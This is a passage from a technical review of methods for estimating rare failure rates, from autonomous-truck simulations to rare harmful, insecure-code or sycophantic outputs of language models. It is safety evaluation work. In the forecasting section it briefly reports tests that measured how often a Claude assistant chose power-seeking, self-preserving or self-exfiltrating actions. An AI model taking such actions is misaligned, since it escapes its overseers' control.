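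They also tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its apparent relative error was under 5% in most settings. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A proposal with two bell shapes performed well, but the testers had to know that two were enough.

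The usual checks do not detect the problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that testers who stop once the estimated variance is small will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on their chosen tolerance, not on the two distributions. The effective sample size has a similar weakness, because it uses only the draws the testers have made.

Testers can also check that the average of all the weights, including those of successes, is close to 1. If they had drawn all 10,000 scenarios from region A, the average would be 0.00001, a sign that they had covered almost none of the profile. But with half the draws from the original profile, the average is close to 1, so the check passes even though B is still missing.

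Comparing several searches is more informative. In a car-following simulation whose true crash rate was unknown, Arief and colleagues found that a proposal distribution built from 64 bell curves gave higher estimates than one built from a single curve, which suggested that the single curve had missed some crashes. Agreement between searches would be weaker evidence that they had missed nothing, since they could all miss the same region.

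Only the draws from the original profile provide a check that does not depend on the search. In the example, 5,000 such draws contained no failure outside A. By the rule of three, failures outside A have a probability of at most 60 in 100,000, so a defensible upper bound on the total is about 61 in 100,000. Importance sampling measures the known failure region precisely, but ruling out unknown ones takes as many samples as it does with direct sampling.

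### Upper bounds and their assumptions

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper bound that holds for a finite number of draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\theta \le \hat\theta + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\,w_{\max},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, which defensive mixing limits to $1/\lambda$. Testers must know both densities exactly, and the draws must be independent. They therefore have to finish learning the proposal before they start the draws that count.

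The last term allows for failures that the sample missed by chance. For regions A and B, with 10,000 simulations, 95% confidence and no failure from B, the three terms are 1, 0.03 and 172 per 100,000. Their sum, 173 per 100,000, is a valid bound because the true rate is 10, but the same number of direct trials would have given a bound of 30 with no failures or 47 with one. Reducing the last term alone to 1 per 100,000 would take 1.7 million simulations, while direct sampling would need 300,000 trials without a failure to bound the whole rate at that level.

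The formula is more useful when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%. With a million simulations and a one-in-a-million chance of error, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling. The surrogate missed some failures, but 85% of the draws came from the original profile.

Arief and colleagues estimate much lower failure rates by assuming more about the shape of the failure region. They call a method efficient if the number of simulations it needs for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than a power of $\log(1/\theta)$. Their proof that importance sampling is efficient requires a proposal distribution with a component at every "dominating point", roughly the most likely failure in each part of the failure region. Testers cannot know whether they have found all these points, so the "relaxed efficiency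 certificate" guarantees only that the estimate is unlikely to fall much below the true rate.

The method assumes that a failure remains a failure if every disturbance is made at least as extreme. So if the car was safe when the vehicle ahead braked at certain strengths, it is also safe whenever that vehicle brakes more gently throughout. One safe test therefore shows that a whole box of milder scenarios is safe. The method treats every scenario not shown to be safe in this way as a failure, so the region of these scenarios contains all the real failures. A neural network gives the region a simpler outline, enlarging it where necessary. The method then finds the dominating points of this larger region and estimates its probability by importance sampling.

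In the car-following simulation, the vehicle ahead changed its acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. Arief and colleagues calculated that checking a crash rate against a limit of $10^{-8}$ would take about 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling. The small error they report applies to their upper bound on the crash rate, which may be far above the actual rate.

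The guarantee fails if a more extreme disturbance can be safer. For example, a car might hit a vehicle that brakes moderately but avoid one that brakes hard, because hard braking triggers the car's emergency system. The proof also assumes normally distributed disturbances. In the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) recommends the method when an upper bound is enough but not when testers want an accurate rate, and warns that the bound becomes loose with many inputs.

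Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for their version of splitting, and it holds even if testers choose the stopping level after seeing the data. The proof uses the same argument about a gambler's fortune as the sequential test described earlier. The bound limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, so at 95% confidence the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. It does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and it assumes that the estimate at each level is, on average, no higher than the true value.

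### A test on a commercial trucking system

Researchers have tested most methods for finding rare driving failures on simple academic programs, which are less robust than commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test that Stanford University and the company Torc Robotics ran on an autonomous truck's software. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the testers added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

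Direct sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The testers then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose errors that cause a collision, and rewards it for choosing likely ones. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses it to produce new ones. The testers did 300 runs with each method, and 94.6% of the adaptive stress testing runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.1% of the diffusion model's.

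Both percentages describe runs in which a program chose the errors to cause collisions, so neither is a failure rate for the truck. Despite the title, Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions by their probability in operation, so the test found failures without estimating how often they occur. Only the direct sample gives information about the rate. Its 2,000 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 0.15% for this scenario under the assumed errors. The testers chose those errors as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor would produce and did not measure them on a real truck. Any simulated rate may also differ from the rate on the road.

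Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than the diffusion model, but they were less representative. It settled on a single pattern of errors, and its collisions required much less likely errors than the diffusion model's did. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked in time, and the testers attributed the other five to the truck's planning software.

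## Rare outputs of a language model to a given prompt

A language model may answer a prompt $x$ safely thousands of times and still have a small probability $q(x)$ of failing on it. Estimating this probability matters most for prompts that users send often. If a million people a day ask a question that the model answers dangerously once in a million times, about one of them will get a dangerous answer each day.

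### Why one response per prompt misleads

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compares one greedy response with 10,000 randomly sampled responses for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy response was harmful for 5 of the requests (1.6%), while at least one of its sampled responses was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

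One random response per prompt can be enough to estimate the average failure rate, but it gives almost no information about any single prompt, since one success in one trial only gives an upper bound of 95% on $q(x)$.

Ten thousand responses are also too few to measure the rarer failures. If a prompt leads to a failure once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has only a 10% chance of containing one. Most methods that need fewer responses than direct sampling use an altered version of the model in which the failure is common.

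### Reweighting responses from an altered model

A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators who can read these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely any response is under both versions of the model. They draw responses from the altered version, $g$, and give each response $y$ the weight

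$$w(y) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{g(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $p$ is the original model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This is importance sampling applied to responses instead of prompts, so the estimate of $q(x)$ is again the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of responses. If 400 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are failures, with an average weight of 0.00025, the original model's failure rate is 400 × 0.00025/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

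As in long simulations, the ratios multiply, so a 200-token response with a ratio of 1.05 per token has a weight of about 17,000. *Estimating Tail Risks* reduces this problem by using the altered model for only the first part of the response. The original model writes the rest, so the later tokens all have a ratio of 1. Switching after 20 tokens reduces the weight in the example to 2.7.

They also use defensive mixing, but they mix the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits extreme weights much less than mixing whole responses would. With a 10% share of the original model, each token's ratio is at most 10, so the combined ratio over 20 tokens could still reach $10^{20}$.

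They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the size of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point. The estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses; 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for harmless but leading questions that sometimes make a model flatter the user or invent facts. It reduced the number of responses needed more for flattery, which was rarer.

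The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 direct responses, so it doesn't test the method at rates far below 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates are also rough near that rate, because one harmful answer in 10,000 responses gives a 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000.

The researchers then used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the paraphrases were not designed to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest paraphrase. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner, but nobody has checked the figure of 1 in 8 million. A failure probability for one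 prompt thus applies only to its exact wording, and estimating the risk across untested prompts is a separate problem.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much lower rates by training the altered model for each event. The training makes the event more likely while penalising departures from the original model's token probabilities. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens, so that they could calculate accurate reference rates. At each step of an ordinary response, they recorded the probability that the next token was the chosen word, and added up these probabilities until the word appeared. Averaging this sum over many responses gives the reference rate, even if the word never appears in any of them.

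In tests on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, the method estimated the rates of 60 words, which ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical word were within a factor of about 15 of the reference rate. Training used another 38,400 responses for each word. Even including training, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computation of direct sampling for rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. But for three words appearing in a set order, an event with a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needed more than twice as much computation as direct sampling.

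The training also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the event is a particular word, the signal can be that word's probability at each step, but there is no equally obvious signal for bad medical advice.

### Extrapolating from mixtures of two models

Logit-path extrapolation estimates the failure rate without using the weights. Before choosing a token, a model calculates a score, or logit, for every possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. The method averages the logits of the two models, giving the original a share $\alpha$ and the altered one a share $1-\alpha$. Each value of $\alpha$ defines a new model, and failures become rarer as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The evaluators measure the failure rate at several values of $\alpha$ where it is below 50% but still high enough to measure easily. They plot the logarithm of the rate against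 $\alpha$, fit a straight line and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, which gives the original model.

Suppose 20% of responses fail at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 2% at $\alpha = 0.6$. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimate of 2 in 10,000. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured rates. If the 2% came from 2 failures in 100 rollouts and chance had produced 4 instead, the rate would appear to fall only fivefold for every 0.2, and the estimate would be 16 in 10,000, eight times as high.

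The method's developers tested it on Qwen3-4B with 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They tried to predict which of the requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Logit-path extrapolation ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts, and better than reweighting did. However, this test measures only the ranking, which would have been just as good if every estimated rate had been ten times too high.

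### Getting the slope from a single batch

Reichherzer and colleagues need only one mixture for their method ALE, published in October 2026. It estimates how often a model fails before and after safety training, and it uses the change in token probabilities between these two versions. Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $d(u\mid h)$ be the log probability of token $u$ before training minus its log probability after training. A family of models is then

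$$p_\alpha(u\mid h) = \frac{p_0(u\mid h)\,e^{\alpha d(u\mid h)}}{Z_\alpha(h)},$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training and $Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ has a different scale from before. The untrained model is at $\alpha = 0$ and the trained one at $\alpha = -1$, while at positive values the suppressed failure becomes more common than it was before training.

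The failure rate at $\alpha$ is the total probability of all failing responses, $P(\alpha) = \sum_{y\in H} p_\alpha(y)$, where $H$ is the set of failures. The derivative of $p_\alpha(y)$ equals $p_\alpha(y)$ times the derivative of its logarithm. Differentiating the sum and dividing by $P(\alpha)$ therefore gives

$$\frac{d\log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \sum_{y\in H} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,G_\alpha(y), \qquad G_\alpha(y) = \frac{d\log p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}.$$

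The fraction $p_\alpha(y)/P(\alpha)$ is the probability of response $y$ given that the response is a failure, so the slope of the log rate is the average of the score $G_\alpha$ over failures. Evaluators can estimate this slope by averaging the scores of the failures in their sample.

The score comes from the same token probabilities. Differentiating $\log p_\alpha(u\mid h)$ gives $d(u\mid h)$ minus the derivative of $\log Z_\alpha(h)$, which is the average of $d$ over all possible next tokens. Adding up the tokens of a response gives

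$$G_\alpha(y) = \sum_t \Bigl(d(y_t\mid h_t) - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_\alpha}[d(u\mid h_t)]\Bigr).$$

If a share $\hat P$ of the responses at $\alpha^*$ are failures, with an average score of $\hat s$, the estimated rate at another point $\beta$ is $\hat P\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$.

For example, suppose a single token determines whether a program is secure. The odds of the insecure token were 1 to 1,000 before training and 1 to 10,000 after it, so each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds by ten. At $\alpha = 2$, the odds are 1 to 10 and 9.1% of programs are insecure. The two tokens' values of $d$ differ by $\ln 10 = 2.30$. The average $d$ lies 9.1% of the way from the secure token's value to the insecure token's, so each failure has a score of 0.909 × 2.30 = 2.09. The estimate for the trained model is $0.091 \times e^{-3\times 2.09}$, or 1.7 in 10,000, compared with a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

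Measuring at $\alpha = 3$ gives a much worse estimate. Half of the programs are insecure and the score is only 1.15, so the estimate is $0.5\times e^{-4\times1.15}$, or 50 in 10,000. The log of the failure rate flattens as the rate approaches 100%, so a slope measured in the flat part is too shallow.

ALE therefore involves finding a straight stretch below this bend before anyone judges a response. In the main experiments, Reichherzer and colleagues generated 128 responses at each of 13 to 23 values of $\alpha$. From the token probabilities, they calculated each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the one at $\alpha = 0$. This divergence levels off once nearly every response is a failure, so they could use its shape to estimate roughly where the log rate is straight. They then judged a single batch of 1,024 responses from near the upper end of that stretch.

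They tested ALE on 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B models they had trained to write more secure code. For 37 of these, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. On 32 of the short tasks, fitting a line to four mixtures with the same total number of judged responses gave a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE. The direct sample contained at least five failures for each of the 41 rates, so the test leaves out rates too low to check this way.

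ALE reduces the number of responses that must be judged more than the number that must be generated. On the short tasks, it used 14,300 judged responses in total, while reweighting with a carefully chosen altered model used 56,100. ALE generated 50,200 responses, including those that were not judged. It therefore saves a lot of work when a person has to judge each response, but little when a program can do it.

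### When the altered model fails in a different way

Reweighting and extrapolation can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model's failures differ from the original's. Suppose a chatbot calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, so it insults the user 11 times in a million. The altered model says "numbskull" in half of its responses, but says "buffoon" no more often than the original.

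A batch of 1,000 responses from the altered model has a 99% chance of containing no "buffoon". If it contains none, reweighting the roughly 500 responses that contain "numbskull" gives an estimated rate of 1 in a million, with an apparent standard error of 3%. This estimate is one eleventh of the true rate, and the error can't be detected from the batch.

Extrapolation gives the same wrong answer. Halfway between the two models, the chatbot says "numbskull" about once in 1,000 responses and "buffoon" still about once in 100,000, so "buffoon" makes up only about 1% of the insults. Extrapolating from the measured rates therefore follows the line for "numbskull" down to 1 in a million. The true line bends near its end, where "buffoon" becomes the more common insult, but the evaluators have no measurements there.

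Yang and colleagues split the variance of the reweighted estimate into two parts that explain the problem. With $N$ responses,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{q^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $r$ is the altered model's failure rate and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original's. Making failures more common reduces the first term. For the two insults, $r$ is one half, so the first term is only 1, but the second is about 82,600. The corresponding figure for direct sampling is about 90,900, so the altered model saves only 9% of the responses. Yang and colleagues add that evaluators cannot reliably estimate $\chi^2$ from their own sample, because the failures that contribute most to it are the ones the altered model rarely produces.

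Reichherzer and colleagues saw this when Qwen3-8B wrote longer functions. After the experiment, they compared the failures from direct sampling with those of the amplified model. Coverage is the share of directly sampled failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The table shows 8 of their 12 cases and lists each estimate divided by the rate from direct sampling, so 1 means the two agree. The last column uses an altered model chosen separately with the cross-entropy method.

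| Weakness in the code | Direct rate per 100,000 | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Reweighting, separately chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption input, after training | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Unsafe file loading, after 8 training steps | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Unsafe file loading, after 9 training steps | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
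| Unchecked signature, after training | 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Predictable encryption input, earlier in training | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Weak encryption, after training | 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Resource exhaustion, after training | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Weak encryption, earlier in training | 720 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

With low coverage, reweighting underestimated the failure rate by factors of up to 77, or overestimated it by a factor of 11 when one rare failure happened to appear with a large weight. Extrapolation was more accurate because the log of the total failure rate stayed close to a straight line even though the kinds of failure changed. With nearly complete coverage, reweighting was more accurate.

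In the file-loading task, the kinds of failure changed. The training taught the model to use a safe loading function, and amplification reverses this training. But the failures left after eight or nine steps already used the safe function. They failed the benchmark's security test because the program did not catch an error that the function raises, so they weren't clear examples of insecure code. After nine steps, ALE's estimate was about eight times too low.

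Making the altered model fail more often does not always improve the estimate. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved $\alpha$ three units beyond the point ALE had chosen. One reweighted estimate fell to 1/283 of the direct rate because the new batch lacked the one program that had supplied 99% of the estimate a unit earlier. Extrapolation is even more sensitive, with only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three after a move of one unit.

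Even with perfect sampling, a curved path limits the accuracy of a straight-line extrapolation. If the second derivative of the log rate is at most $C$ in absolute value, extrapolating over a distance $\Delta$ can produce an error of up to $C\Delta^2/2$ in the log rate. A curvature of 0.1 over 5.5 units could make the estimated rate wrong by a factor of 4.5. Evaluators can estimate the curvature only on the part of the path they measured.

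ALE also reports the reweighted estimate from the same batch as a check. A large gap between the two estimates, such as the hundredfold difference in the table's first row, is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods would give 1 in a million for the two insults.

### Methods that use only the original model

Weighted ensemble sampling reallocates effort while the original model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it from molecular simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*:

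1. Start many responses to the same prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the model write until a checkpoint, then group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Within each group, copy or drop responses at random until every group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at later checkpoints, let the model finish, and add up the weights of the failures.

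Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look suspicious, so their total weight is 0.01. The program replaces them with 500 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the others, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 50 of the suspicious copies and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the unfinished responses, because each one keeps its weight on average. But a poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. A failure from a response that looked harmless cannot have a very large weight. With two equal groups, no response counts more than twice as much as it would in direct sampling.

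Liu and colleagues gave TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters, the start of a children's story and counted a toxic ending as a failure. About a million direct samples gave a reference failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Grouping responses by the toxicity of the text so far did worse than direct sampling, because an early fragment rarely contains anything toxic. They got better results by first grouping responses by the model's internal activity and switching to toxicity later. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 times as many responses to match the precision of the best version. Still, the estimate from a single run of 14,336 responses had a standard deviation 1.6 times the failure rate.

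Another test used Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per estimate. The reference rates for the three prompts reported in the main text were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can already measure reasonably well. The comparison therefore does not show how the method performs on rare failures of a larger model.

A weighted sample remains useful if evaluators later widen the definition of failure. For another story prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the reference failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000 responses. The ensemble's existing responses gave an estimate of 28.5, while reweighted responses from a model altered for the narrower definition gave 12.1.

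Markov chain methods edit finished responses instead. The program cuts a response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and usually keeps the new version if it is closer to the rare behaviour. A less extreme version has a lower chance of replacing the old one. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) run such chains with several strengths of preference. The chains sample from

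$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y),$$

where $\phi(y)$ scores the behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Since the program knows how strongly each chain favoured each response, it can combine the samples and recover the original distribution. This needs only the model's text, not its token probabilities, provided that the evaluators can have the model continue from a cut.

Dorman and colleagues studied how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, produces text that is hard to read. They found far rarer text with Markov chains than with direct sampling, using about 400 million tokens for each method. Some of the estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the chains, so they may be right only to the nearest power of ten.

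The method also needs a score that changes gradually, so that small edits can lead towards the failure. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their word events, using 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. The tested method was accurate for moderately rare words, but found no examples of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Eshra and colleagues' black-box method, RareTrap, needs even less access, using only prompts and complete responses. It searches over artificial prompts by splitting, so it estimates how often prompts from a chosen distribution lead to a failure, rather than how often one given prompt does. They estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens as 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. Splitting saved little on the GPT-5.4 estimate, which took 1,900 prompts, because directly sampling that many would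 have produced about 25 such responses. For Claude, directly sampling 3,700 prompts would have produced only one or two.

The results for Claude also depend on its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the artificial prompts. In four comparisons on open models, the method's average estimates agreed with direct sampling. To estimate the failure rate for one fixed prompt, evaluators who can only send it and read the complete response still have to use direct sampling.

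### What researchers have tested on large models

Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because checking an estimate of a rare failure takes many direct samples. For each method, the table lists the access it needs and its most demanding tests.

| Method | Access needed | Largest model tested | Lowest rates checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, altered activations | Weights, examples of the failure | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | About 1 in 10,000 |
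| Reweighting, trained model | Weights, a signal to train on | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) | About 1 in a billion, for single words |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities of two models | Qwen3-4B | About 1 in 100,000, ranking only |
| ALE | Token probabilities before and after training | Qwen3-8B | A few in 100,000 |
| Weighted ensemble | Unfinished responses, preferably internal activity | Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 80,000, on a much smaller model |
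| Markov chains | Text continued from a cut | TinyStories-8M in the original study | About 1 in 100,000, for single words |
| Black-box splitting over prompts | Prompts and responses | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Only on open models |

None of these studies estimated how often an AI agent fails over many steps. *Estimating Tail Risks* tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, although it gives formulas for longer conversations. An agent's run includes its reasoning, its commands and the results its tools return. The probabilities of the tools' results cancel in the weight, because they are the same for both models given the same commands. The probabilities of the model's own tokens remain, and if the ratio between the two models' probabilities averages 1.001 per token, the weight after 50,000 tokens is about $5\times10^{21}$.

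Extrapolation avoids these weights, and evaluators could in principle measure a whole agent's failure rate at several mixtures. But nobody has shown that the logarithm of the failure rate stays linear for runs this long. The programs in ALE's tests had at most 160 tokens.

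## Estimating failures that the test set never showed

A developer might test a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send a billion. Users will send kinds of prompt too rare to appear in the test, and the chatbot may fail on some of them. If it never failed in the test, the developer has no failures to count or reweight. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk anyway, either by extrapolating from the prompts on which the model came closest to failing or by calculating it from the model's internal activity.

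### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the failure probability $q$ of each individual prompt, which evaluators can estimate even when it is far too low for a failure to appear in one response. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ test prompts at random from the operational profile and estimate $q$ for each.
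2. Convert each probability to a risk score, $r = -\ln(-\ln q)$. Taking logarithms twice spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Rank the scores. The $i$th highest gets the value $S = i/(m+1)$, an estimate of the share of all prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(r) = ar + b$, to the ten highest scores.
5. For a deployment of $n$ prompts, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

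$$r_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad q_n = \exp\left(-e^{-r_n}\right).$$

The result, $q_n$, is the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ should reach, so it is a forecast for the riskiest prompt in the deployment. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest value approximately follows one of three standard shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in whose tail $\ln S$ falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape for language models but do not prove it.

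Suppose that after a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-6}$ for one in 1,000. Then $a = -8.0$ and $b = -27.9$. For 100,000 prompts, $r_n = -2.05$ and $q_n$ is 0.042%. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the exponent by 0.75, so the exponents from $n = 100$ to $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ are −8, −6, −4.5, −3.4 and −2.5. The riskiest of a million prompts should therefore fail about 0.3% of the time.

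Small differences in the test scores change the forecast a great deal. If the line had given $10^{-5}$ for one prompt in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1.1%, 26 times higher.

The line gives the overall failure rate as well as the riskiest prompt's failure probability. In the first example, averaging $q$ along the whole line gives a rate of about 3 in 100 million, so a million prompts have a 3% chance of producing at least one failure. The riskiest 0.1% of prompts account for 96% of the rate, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains only about one of them.

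### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the results on up to 90,000 others. The systems under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In another experiment, the prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a Claude assistant, and a failure was choosing a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating action in a multiple-choice question. (Self-exfiltration means copying its own weights or important data elsewhere.)

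The study reports average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: riskiest prompt's probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
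| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned choices: riskiest instructions' probability | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above 50% | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 47 on average, but the probabilities in that experiment ranged over tens of orders of magnitude, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. To study the chance of at least one failure, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, but they drew these with repeats from the same 100,000, so the largest deployments contained no new kinds of prompt.

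Most of the results on dangerous substances use a narrow definition of failure. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, although a model could give the same information in many other words. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and looking for the keyword anywhere in the response. Their forecasts for the riskiest of up to 10,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that no deployment prompt would be riskier than the riskiest test prompt. When no test prompt reached a 50% failure probability but a deployment prompt did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

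*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response, instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests, and the formula predicted the results on the other 70% well. The test was easy because the 70% was only just over twice as large as the 30% and consisted of paraphrases of the same 309 requests.

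### When the forecast is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions that the extrapolation relies on. The tail must be log-linear, meaning that $\ln S$ keeps falling in a straight line as far as the deployment size. The test set must also contain the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in deployment. Drawing the test prompts at random from the operational profile doesn't guarantee this, because a small sample can easily miss a rare kind.

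They split the forecast's error into parts. If $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, then

$$\hat r - r_{\max} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

$T$ is sampling noise, which is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. Apart from its scale, its distribution is the same for every model. When the line goes through ten scores, $T$ is positive on average, so it tends to make the forecast too high. A different formula for $S$ in step 3 can remove this bias, but not the scatter around it.

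$C$ comes from the curvature of the tail. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. $G$ is the error from a risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low. The remainder is small for some tails but can be as large as the noise for very heavy tails or for scores with a fixed maximum.

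Missing kinds of prompt can distort the estimate far more than the other errors do. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 is written in a rare dialect and the chatbot fails on half of these. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. The line would still give an overall failure rate of 3 in 100 million, but the true rate would be 5 in 100,000, over 1,600 times higher. A test of 1,000 random prompts can't rule out a missing kind that makes up 0.3% of use and on which the chatbot always fails, no matter how low the scores are.

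Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real prompts from WildChat that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic. They counted a response as a failure if it began with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the worst forecast for each model, the riskiest prompt's actual probability of failure was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

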